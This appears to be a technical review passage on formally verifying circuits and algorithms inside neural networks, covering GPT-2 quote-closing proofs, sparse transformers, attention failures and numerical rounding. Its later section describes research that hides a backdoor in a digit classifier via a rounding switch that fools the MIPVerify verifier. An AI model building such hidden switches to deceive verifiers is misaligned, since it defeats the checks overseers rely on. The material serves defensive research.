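The circuits found with proofs all hold over their regions, because the search rejects any that don't. More surprisingly, they have at most about three more components than the circuits found by sampling. The proof-based search is much slower than the sample-based search, which takes less than a second.

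For the digits and photographs, the guarantee allowed a tolerance of 2 logits and covered only the correct answer's logit, so a circuit could satisfy it and still choose a different answer from the network. In a variation on the digits, the circuit had to score the correct answer well above the highest-scoring wrong answer, and 73% of the sample-based circuits did.

This search also set the removed components to zero, which many researchers distrust. Hadad and colleagues therefore also looked for circuits that tolerate any values the removed components take in the full network as its input varies over a region. Of the digit circuits found using zeros, 58% passed this test, as did 56% of those found using averages. For the photographs, with a tolerance of 0.1, every method kept about 65 of the 72 filters, too many for the circuit to explain much.

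### Two correct circuits with nothing in common

A circuit should also be small, but there are several ways to define the smallest one. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that combines six components using XOR. Given two bits x and y, the components compute

y, x, x, x XOR y, x XOR y, and 0.

All the components except the first cancel out, so the network outputs y. The first component is a correct circuit by itself. The second and fourth together also form a correct circuit, because x XOR (x XOR y) = y, but neither works alone. The two circuits share no components, and no part of either could be left out.

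Removing components one at a time can also stop too early. The first three components compute y XOR x XOR x, which is y. Removing any one of them gives a wrong circuit, but removing the last two together gives a correct one.

This can't happen if adding components to a correct circuit never makes it wrong. Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition holds when the circuit has to tolerate a wide enough range of replacement values, under a technical assumption about how those values combine. Removing components one at a time then always ends with a circuit that contains no smaller correct circuit, though a different circuit elsewhere in the network might still be smaller. Searching for the smallest circuit overall took thousands of verifier runs per image, even with 34 neurons.

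### Four properties of a quote-closing circuit

Verifiers that take minutes on these networks are far from able to handle GPT-2. Somani got a proof for a model of that size by changing the model until the circuit was easy to check.

The task is to close a quotation. Each prompt contains an opening quotation mark, and the model has to choose a single or double closing mark to match. The specification looks only at the logits of these two marks and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. A short reference program gives the right answer. Somani checks four properties of the circuit over a fixed list of prompts:

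- **Equivalence:** the circuit chooses the same mark as the reference program on every prompt.
- **Invariance:** prompts that differ only in irrelevant content get the same answer.
- **Edge necessity:** for each connection in the circuit, or edge, there is at least one prompt whose answer changes when the edge is deleted.
- **Robustness:** the answer stays the same if every number in the final residual stream changes by up to ε, in any combination.

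The properties overlap, since invariance follows from equivalence if the reference program ignores irrelevant content. Edge necessity doesn't mean that the circuit is the smallest possible, as the XOR example shows.

### Making the model easier to verify

Somani made four changes to the GPT-2 design:

1. Sparsemax, which is piecewise linear, replaces softmax.
2. LeakyReLU replaces the smooth function that GPT-2 uses between its linear steps. It leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, so it has two straight pieces, like a ReLU.
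3. Layer normalisation is gone. Over 5,000 steps of further training, fixed constants gradually took the place of the quantities that the model's 25 normalisation steps divide by. The constants could then be merged into the neighbouring weights.
4. Short programs replace the attention scores of selected heads. A program chooses which positions to read from the tokens and their order. Trained weights still determine what the head copies from those positions.

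The first three changes made the model slightly worse at predicting web text, raising its perplexity from about 23.0 to 24.7.

Somani first tried replacing layer normalisation with a piecewise-linear substitute, but this hurt the model more than removing it did and was harder to verify. In one small test model, the verifier couldn't determine whether the model was robust on 64 of 128 inputs, because tiny disturbances could move the substitute from one linear piece to another. No disturbance was found that changed an answer.

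The fourth change was needed because sparsemax fixes only part of attention. The model still multiplies queries by keys, and at GPT-2's width these products make the problem intractable for the solver.

### One wrong prompt in 512

Before replacing any attention heads, Somani looked for circuits that were already exact. Somani also used a second task, choosing a square or curly closing bracket, which requires the same algorithm with different symbols. Each round of the search used all the prompts seen so far to select a circuit, then tested that circuit once on new prompts.

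| Round | Prompts used to select | New prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The quote circuit's one wrong answer in round C rules out a proof, though most interpretability researchers would be very happy with these scores. The bracket circuit from round C was exact only because it included all 144 of the model's attention heads. It had 340 edges, compared with 17 for the quote circuit.

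A simple algorithm doesn't guarantee a compact circuit. The two tasks need the same algorithm, so the difference probably comes from how training happened to spread each behaviour across the network.

The perfect scores in rounds A and B are also weaker evidence than they look. A circuit that is wrong on one prompt in 512 has a 61% chance of getting all 256 random prompts right. An earlier pilot gave even weaker evidence. Both circuits seemed exact on its 128 prompts, but these were only 16 different prompts, each repeated eight times.

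### Building the circuit instead

Somani concluded that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". The new domain was the 1,280 prompts from round C, half of which need a single quotation mark and half a double one. It included the prompts previously held back for testing, so there was no longer any test of whether the circuit works on other prompts.

The quote circuit relied mainly on two attention heads, in the eighth and tenth layers. A search found a short program for each, but putting the programs into the model made some answers wrong. Training the whole model eventually fixed the answers, but they then stayed correct even with both programs removed, so the model didn't need the programs for the behaviour they were supposed to explain.

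Most of the route around the two heads existed before the extra training that seemed to have built it. When Somani set the outputs of both original heads to zero in the model from before the replacement, it still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly, so the extra training had only covered the other 24.

The final version prevents training from adding to this backup route by freezing every weight outside the two program heads. The trainable weights can affect the output only through those heads, so with the heads removed, the model computes exactly what it did before training. The backup route still gets 1,256 prompts right.

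With this restriction, the altered model and the circuit by itself both answer all 1,280 prompts correctly. The head in the tenth layer turned out to be unnecessary, which left a chain with three edges:

token embeddings → first LeakyReLU layer → program head → the two logits.

Roughly, the first layer detects the kind of quotation mark, and the head copies this information to the end of the prompt. The altered model's perplexity is 25.6.

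### The 66.61-second proof

For any one prompt, the circuit is simple enough to calculate exactly. The positions the program selects are fixed, and arithmetic with exact fractions determines the sign of each LeakyReLU unit's input. Everything else is linear, so the two logits are also exact fractions, and comparing them gives the circuit's output mark.

The circuit's answers match the reference program on all 1,280 prompts. Deleting any one of its three edges changes the answer on exactly half of the prompts (640). This is expected of a chain, because cutting any edge stops all information about the opening mark, so the circuit then gives the same answer on every prompt.

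Robustness requires a little more algebra. Each logit is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the final residual stream, plus a constant. Let w₁ to w₇₆₈ be the differences between the two marks' weights. Changing every number by up to ε can reduce the margin by at most

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₇₆₈|).

The answer is therefore safe up to a radius equal to the margin divided by the sum in brackets. Across the 1,280 prompts, the smallest radius is 0.01515 and the median is 0.0226. The smallest radius is about 5% of the typical spread of values near the model's output, which is about 0.3.

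Checking all four properties on all the prompts took 66.61 seconds. An earlier approach, which described the whole circuit to the solver as constraints, took about 494 seconds to set up a single prompt. At that rate, 1,280 prompts would take about a week.

### What this adds to running the prompts

Three of the four properties can be checked by running the circuit. Running it on 1,280 prompts settles equivalence, and comparing the answers settles invariance. Three more runs, each with one edge deleted, settle edge necessity. This left nothing for a solver to search for, and its measured search time was zero.

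Robustness can't be checked by enumeration alone, but it can be checked with the formula above, without a solver. Robustness here concerns disturbances to numbers inside the model, which may not correspond to any change in a prompt. Exact fractions rule out rounding errors in the proof, but not in the program that people would run.

The theorem leaves out a great deal:

- It doesn't cover the original model. In particular, nothing shows that the original attention heads follow the programs that replaced them.
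- It doesn't cover other prompts. Somani reports a very short input outside the list that is a counterexample.
- It doesn't cover the full vocabulary. The model might give some third token a higher logit than either quotation mark.

The second limit may be easier to relax than it looks. In this circuit, no information moves between positions until the program head reads from them, so the logits depend only on which tokens the head reads and where they are. If the head reads only the opening mark, one could check each possible opening token at each of the model's 1,024 positions. That would cover every prompt on which the program finds the right mark, whatever else the prompt contains. The resulting theorem would be much stronger than one about 1,280 prompts, and its proof would rely on understanding the circuit, but Somani doesn't attempt it.

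### The route around the circuit

The backup route matters more for interpretability than the size of the domain does. Removing both program heads leaves 98% of the answers unchanged, so verifying the circuit doesn't fully explain how the model produces the behaviour, nor does it let us remove the behaviour by removing the circuit.

The backup route partly depends on the circuit that Somani had first selected. Removing that entire circuit, rather than just its two heads, left 710 correct answers, compared with about 640 expected from guessing. The backup presumably shares the early part of the circuit and then uses different heads.

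None of the four properties would reveal such a route. Equivalence and edge necessity both concern the circuit running alone. To show that a behaviour depends on a circuit, one has to remove the circuit from the full model and see whether the behaviour survives. Somani found the problem this way, but many claims about circuits rest only on showing that the circuit is sufficient. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* also notes that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer, so there is no known correct circuit to compare against.

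### Training models to have small circuits

Circuits might be simpler in a model trained with fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

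One of these circuits also closes quotations, and it uses the same two steps as Somani's. Its 12 nodes are single neurons and its 9 edges are single weights, whereas each of Somani's three edges joins whole layers or heads. Gao and colleagues found that their circuits could do the tasks alone, and that deleting them from the full model badly damaged its performance.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. The researchers saw from this that a very long list could make it fail, because the average falls even though the nesting hasn't changed. The full model did fail on such lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

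Somani tried to verify short programs as descriptions of circuits derived from this work, using a solver to compare each program with a small ReLU network trained to imitate the circuit. For bracket counting, the solver proved that the program and the network agree over a limited domain. For quotations, the program matched all the examples but failed on the sequence `!"!`. Even the successful proof is about the ReLU network and not directly about the trained transformer.

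There is some reason to doubt the circuits themselves. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, used a similar method to look for a circuit that does an absurd task, writing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, where the model should write "he" or "she". About 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task. If a search can find a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, finding a small circuit is weak evidence that the model uses it.

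In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts where the two people had different genders. Many of these circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those prompts right. A proof that such a circuit works on the original prompts would be valid, but it would describe a shortcut that the model evidently doesn't rely on. Drori attributes the failures to the search method rather than to sparse training. Drori also replaced removed values with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages.

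Later findings are mixed. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many individual weights in these models have an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained sparse and ordinary transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in simple logic proofs. Whether the two kinds of model seemed to use the same attention heads depended heavily on how the researchers broke ties between heads with equal scores.

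Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse training also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model of the same ability, and they don't expect sparse models to become as capable as frontier models.

### Guarantees for larger language models

Other researchers have proved weaker guarantees for unaltered language models. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the problem that changing a few examples can change which circuit a search finds. They run an existing search many times, leaving out a random selection of examples each time, and keep a component only if it appears in nearly every run. Suppose each run drops 90% of the examples on average, and a component appears in more than 95% of runs. Their theorem then guarantees, with high statistical confidence, that adding, deleting or replacing any five examples wouldn't change the decision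 to include it.

This works on GPT-2 Small because it doesn't require reasoning about the weights. For the same reason, it doesn't show that the circuit agrees with the model, so a search that reliably finds the same wrong circuit would pass.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, do reason about the weights, one layer at a time. Researchers often interpret a language model through a simpler network trained to reproduce what happens at one layer, using a small number of active features that people can label. Ladner and Althoff use a verifier to bound how far this simpler network can depart from the model when someone rewords the input. For an early layer of GPT-2, they typically proved that no value is off by more than 1, which is about as much as rewording changes the model's own values. The bounds were worse for later layers, and not only because the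 verifier overestimates the error, since attacks also found large errors there.

Retraining one of the stand-ins with verification in mind reduced the proven error by about 90%. Even then, only 2 or 3 of its 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest when the input was reworded. Part of the problem is GPT-2 itself, which changes its next-word prediction for 21% of prompts when one word is replaced with a synonym.

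These bounds also don't combine into a theorem about the whole model. The verifier can't yet propagate a set of inputs through all the layers, so Ladner and Althoff start each layer with a new region that encloses the internal values reworded inputs produce there.

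## Failures on rare inputs and from rounding

When no theorem covers a whole model, the evidence that it follows an algorithm comes from tests. Some networks pass random tests almost perfectly but fail on inputs that those tests rarely include. Others pass a verifier's check but fail on a real computer, because the proof is about exact arithmetic and the computer rounds.

### Remembering one bit

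Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, gave transformers a very simple memory task. Each string consists of instructions followed by bits. The instruction w writes the next bit to memory, i means that the next bit doesn't matter, and after r the network has to output the bit written last. In the string

w 0 i 1 w 1 i 0 r

the answer is 1. The task takes its name from the flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stores one bit. Two transformer layers are enough in principle. One can attach each bit to its instruction, and the other can attend to the latest write.

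The training strings each had 256 instructions, of which about 80% were ignores, 10% writes and 10% reads. Almost all the trained transformers made no errors on 26,508 reads from new strings of the same kind. Liu and colleagues then tested the transformers on "sparse" strings, with 98% ignores, and "dense" strings, with 10% ignores. The transformers made sporadic errors on both. The error rate varied widely between random seeds, and even between checkpoints of the same training run.

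The first test was unlikely to reveal the errors that appear on sparse strings. With 10% writes, the chance that the 100 instructions before a read contain no write is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. The test's 26,508 reads should therefore include less than one such case on average. With 1% writes, as in the sparse strings, the chance is about 37%.

Liu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997. It had 133,000 parameters, compared with 19 million for the main transformer, and trained for a twentieth as many steps, but it made no errors on the unusual strings in any of 100 runs. A recurrent network can overwrite an old bit when a new one arrives, whereas a transformer keeps every earlier token available and its attention has to pick out the right one each time. The LSTM's perfect score is only test evidence, and Liu and colleagues note that recurrent networks might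 fail over extremely long distances. But a network that holds one bit in two tight clusters of hidden states would be a good candidate for the region method described earlier.

### Diluted attention and wrong positions

Liu and colleagues offer two main explanations. One is dilution, in which the softmax leak grows with the number of positions, so the latest write can receive too little attention in a long string. Dilution can't explain all the failures, because the transformers also failed on dense strings, where the latest write is usually very close.

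The other explanation is that attention selects the wrong write. Suppose a head's score rises by 0.1 with each later instruction, but writes of 1 score 0.5 higher than writes of 0. If a 0 comes three instructions after a 1, the old 1 is still 0.2 ahead and gets more attention. Multiplying all the scores by 100 raises its lead to 20, so the head gives almost all its attention to the wrong bit. Liu and colleagues prove that in a simplified one-layer model, attention can concentrate on the wrong position unless the weights satisfy an exact condition.

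Their experiments are consistent with this. A training penalty that favored sharper attention cut the errors by about a factor of ten but didn't eliminate them. In one network trained this way, a head's attention pattern matched the ideal solution, but another network sometimes attended to a write near the start of the string instead of the latest one. Near-discrete attention therefore doesn't establish that a network selects the right position.

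Training on unusual strings reduced errors the most. When the training data mixed strings containing 10%, 90% and 98% ignores, errors became much rarer, and tests detected none in 6 of 25 runs. Additional ordinary data, longer training and larger networks helped far less. Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers in all, and no other change reliably removed the errors on both kinds of string.

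A large margin would have prevented only some of these failures. If the latest write's attention score always exceeded the others by enough, dilution couldn't change the answer at this length. But where the head gives the wrong write the highest score, the idealised model with hard attention is wrong too, and a larger margin would only put more attention on that write.

### Later designs and current language models

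In 2025, several groups changed how transformers handle position. Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, argue that ordinary attention handles relevance and position separately, so favoring recent tokens can conflict with favoring relevant ones. Their method first discards every token whose relevance score is below a threshold, then measures distance by counting only the remaining tokens. The latest write instruction is then always the nearest, however many ignore instructions follow it.

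Small four-layer networks trained with each of nine methods got every ordinary string right. The table shows, for some of these methods, the share of unusual strings the networks got completely right, averaged over four runs.

| Method | Sparse strings | Dense strings |
|---|---|---|
| No position encoding | 99.97% | 0.15% |
| Rotary encoding, the standard in language models | 72.8% | 100% |
| Forgetting transformer, which favours recent tokens | 93.4% | 100% |
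| Opper and colleagues' method | 100% | 100% |

*PaTH Attention* (2025) makes the position encoding depend on the tokens between two positions, and reports that this solves memory tasks on which rotary encoding struggles. Adding recurrent layers isn't enough by itself, because *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer--RNN Hybrids* (2025) found that hybrid networks still learned shortcuts through attention unless attention training started late. Writing out intermediate steps may not be enough either. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025), transformers that did so generalised poorly to sequences longer than those in training, while an LSTM trained on lengths up to 20 stayed perfect up to length 30.

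Large language models have a similar problem with information that changes. *Unable to Forget* (2025) gave models a stream of updates to several keys and asked for the latest value of each, which is close to a flip-flop task with many memory cells. The models often returned overwritten values. At first these came from just before the latest update, but as the number of updates grew, the models returned older ones. *Learning to Forget* (2026) summarises the result as accuracy falling towards zero in proportion to the logarithm of the number of old values, even though the right answer comes immediately before the question. Telling the models to ignore old values barely helped. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models it tested, earlier values interfered with later ones more than later values interfered with earlier ones. More than 97% of the wrong answers showed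 no sign of uncertainty.

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) found a related failure in GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They asked the models to copy strings with many repeated parts, such as long sequences of 0s and 1s. Accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer strings, although these fitted easily into the models' context. In one test, they repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols up to a length of 1,000 and then flipped some symbols at random. The models copied less accurately when more blocks remained intact.

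Wen and colleagues think the models find their place by matching similar stretches of text instead of counting positions, so they attend to the wrong copy when a stretch repeats. This is the second of Liu and colleagues' explanations, on a much larger scale. The models had this weakness even though they were capable enough to do gold-medal mathematics. No one seems to have published a flip-flop test of the models that have since replaced them.

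### Long carries

The Neural GPU, which Kaiser and Sutskever introduced in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015), was the first neural network to learn long binary multiplication from examples. It applies the same small set of operations once for each symbol of the input, so it has enough steps to pass a carry along the full length of a number. Each step updates a position using only its neighbours. The design also cuts off values near the ends of their range to try to make them more "digital".

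In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016), Price, Zaremba and Sutskever trained these networks to add numbers of about 20 digits. The successful ones got more than 99% of random sums of much longer numbers completely right, but usually failed when a carry had to pass through many digits. In 999,999 + 1, for instance, the last digits produce a carry that passes through the other five 9s. Decimal adders typically became unreliable after about 6 digits of carrying, and binary adders after about 20.

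It's easy to calculate how rarely a random test would include such a case. When adding two random decimal numbers, a carry starts wherever the two digits add up to at least 10, which has a probability of 45%. It passes through the next place if the digits there add up to exactly 9, which has a probability of 10%. In a 100-digit sum, the expected number of carries that pass through at least k places is therefore

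(100 − k) × 0.45 × 0.1^k.

In a random binary sum, a carry starts at any given place with 25% probability and passes through each following place with 50% probability. The table gives the chance that such a sum contains a carry of the listed length.

| Places the carry passes through | 100-digit decimal sums | 100-digit binary sums |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 3 |
| 10 | 1 in 250 million | 1 in 46 |
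| 20 | 1 in 3 × 10^18 | 1 in 52,000 |
| 30 | 1 in 3 × 10^28 | 1 in 61 million |

A network that failed on every carry through seven or more places would still get over 99.999% of random decimal sums right. A test of a million sums has a 0.4% chance of including a carry through ten places. People who know how addition works can write down such a sum, much as a solver found the seven copies of 4 that made the histogram program fail.

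Adding long carries to the training data let the networks handle longer carries, but still only up to a limit. With training numbers of 20 digits, they learned to carry for 20 digits but usually not for 30. The limit also depended on the random seed. Price and colleagues trained a decimal adder from 1,121 seeds and measured how long a carry had to be before the network was wrong more than half the time. For 94% of the seeds, this length was between 7 and 9 digits. Another 5.5% reached at least 33, and the best reached 112. By a rough extrapolation, finding a network that could carry for 1,000 digits would take 200 million attempts.

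Multiplication failed on inputs that look even easier. One network could multiply 2 by 2, but not when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it, and it got 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits wrong when they were padded with zeros. A random pair of 100-digit numbers has this form with probability 10^−198. Different networks failed on different padded pairs, so averaging several networks fixes those errors. However, all of the networks failed on long carries.

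A large margin on ordinary sums wouldn't have prevented these failures, because the margin was negative on the sums with long carries. Ruling out such failures requires a proof that covers every sum, such as the induction on digits described earlier.

### The order of additions

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. In the common 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 10^17 are 16 apart, so adding 1 to 10^17 changes nothing. The order of additions then matters:

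(10^17 + 1) − 10^17 = 0
(10^17 − 10^17) + 1 = 1

The differences are tiny but not zero for numbers of ordinary size. The order of addition varies in practice because software libraries and chips split up long sums in different ways to save time. A verifier that uses exact real-number arithmetic, or adds in a different order, is therefore checking a slightly different network from the one people run.

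Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this difference into an attack on MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory. They used small image classifiers and looked for images that the verifier had wrongly certified as robust:

1. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify only just certified it, so that darkening it by another ten-millionth would have lost the certificate.
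2. They used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the margin closest to zero.
3. They made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the pixels and kept those that lowered the margin, until rounding errors pushed it below zero.

They tried this on 64 images with five ways of running the network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest way, which also rounds the most, accounted for 32 of those. The largest margin that the last step overcame was 0.00032.

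If MIPVerify had certified only images with a margin of at least 0.001, none of these attacks would have worked. CROWN's looser bounds had the effect of requiring such a margin, and it certified none of the dimmed digits that Jia and Rinard tested. But Jia and Rinard warn against relying on a threshold, because the network's designer can make its scores arbitrarily large. They built a network with a unit that CROWN proved to be always off, although rounding could switch it on very slightly. Multiplying the output by 10 million turned this error into a score of ordinary size.

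### A network built to deceive a verifier

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, designed a network around the sum above. For some inputs, one of its units has to compute 10^17 − 10^17 + 1. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1, but the solvers inside MIPVerify lost the 1 to rounding and got 0. The unit acts as a switch that can turn on in use, even though the verifier treats it as permanently off.

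They used the switch to hide a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. If the top left pixel is brighter than 5% of the maximum, the network adds one to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is always black in the standard images, so tests on those images don't trigger the backdoor. MIPVerify reported that permitted changes to the pixels could cause errors on 4.38% of test images, the same as for the network without the backdoor. The true figure was 100%, because brightening that pixel was a permitted change.

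A weight of 10^17 is easy to spot, but Zombori and colleagues could also spread a similarly large factor over 50 layers, with weights averaging about 2. As a defence, they suggest changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion, which leaves the classifier's accuracy the same but stops the two huge numbers from cancelling. In about half the cases, the switch then stays off permanently. In the others it still works, and in their test with a change of this size, the verifier found the backdoor on 98.3% of the images. They expect other numerical attacks to get around this defence.

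A large margin would not have helped here, because the rounding error changes the scores abruptly rather than slightly. The verifier can report a large margin for the right answer while the running network gives the wrong one by an equally large margin.

Verifiers that round their own bounds safely, as many bound-propagation tools do, avoid this mistake. They can still be wrong about a deployed network if they model it in full precision. An attacker can design a network that behaves as certified on most systems but swaps its two classes on one chosen system. Every bound is then correct for the full-precision model, but again no margin in the proof helps, because the proof doesn't describe the arithmetic the computer performs.

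Trained networks that haven't been tampered with are unlikely to contain such switches. Their weights aren't enormous, and Zombori and colleagues found that tiny changes to the weights barely affected an ordinary classifier. For the small networks whose algorithms researchers have recovered, rounding is therefore more likely to leave a small gap in the proof than to cause a dramatic failure, but that gap must be closed before the theorem applies to the running program.

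### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sound rounding | Rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and allows for the network's own rounding | Looser bounds; a faster algorithm or a less precise chip can invalidate the proof |
| Exact rational arithmetic | Removes rounding from the verifier | Probably very slow; the proof covers only a network that also runs exactly |
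| Fixed execution order | Makes the verifier and the network do the same operations in the same order | Gives up some fast parallel code; the proof covers one implementation |
| Verified semantics in a proof assistant | Defines the computer's arithmetic formally and has a program check each step of the proof | A lot of proof-writing; the definitions must match the real hardware |

Jia and Rinard consider sound rounding more practical than exact arithmetic because no deep learning library they knew of could run a network exactly. An exact verifier would therefore prove properties of a program that nobody uses. Somani's exact fractions have the same limitation. Fixing the order of additions is difficult on parallel hardware, where a single long sum can have exponentially many possible orders, as Zombori and colleagues point out. The alternative is a proof that covers every possible order.

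Such a proof is possible if the margin is large enough. When a computer adds 1,000 products of size at most 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error is at most about 0.06 by a standard worst-case bound, whatever the order of addition. A margin of more than 0.12 between two such sums would therefore be safe. A deep network may need a much larger margin, because errors can compound.

Proof assistants could also rule out bugs in the verifier itself. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), which covers certificates based on how quickly a network's output can change with its input, cites a formally verified robustness certifier. But verifying the certifier's code isn't enough if its theorem is about real numbers and the network runs in floating point.

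Jia and Rinard also suggest making the network discrete. If all activations and weights are multiples of 1/16, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 1/256. Rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 then removes any rounding error smaller than 1/512, whatever the hardware or the order of addition. Binarised networks already work this way, though they lose some accuracy, and a near-discrete network could do so with a clean-up step after each layer. This solves only the rounding problem. When a flip-flop network retrieves an old bit or an adder drops a carry, the wrong value may be exactly 0 or 1, and the clean-up step would leave it unchanged.
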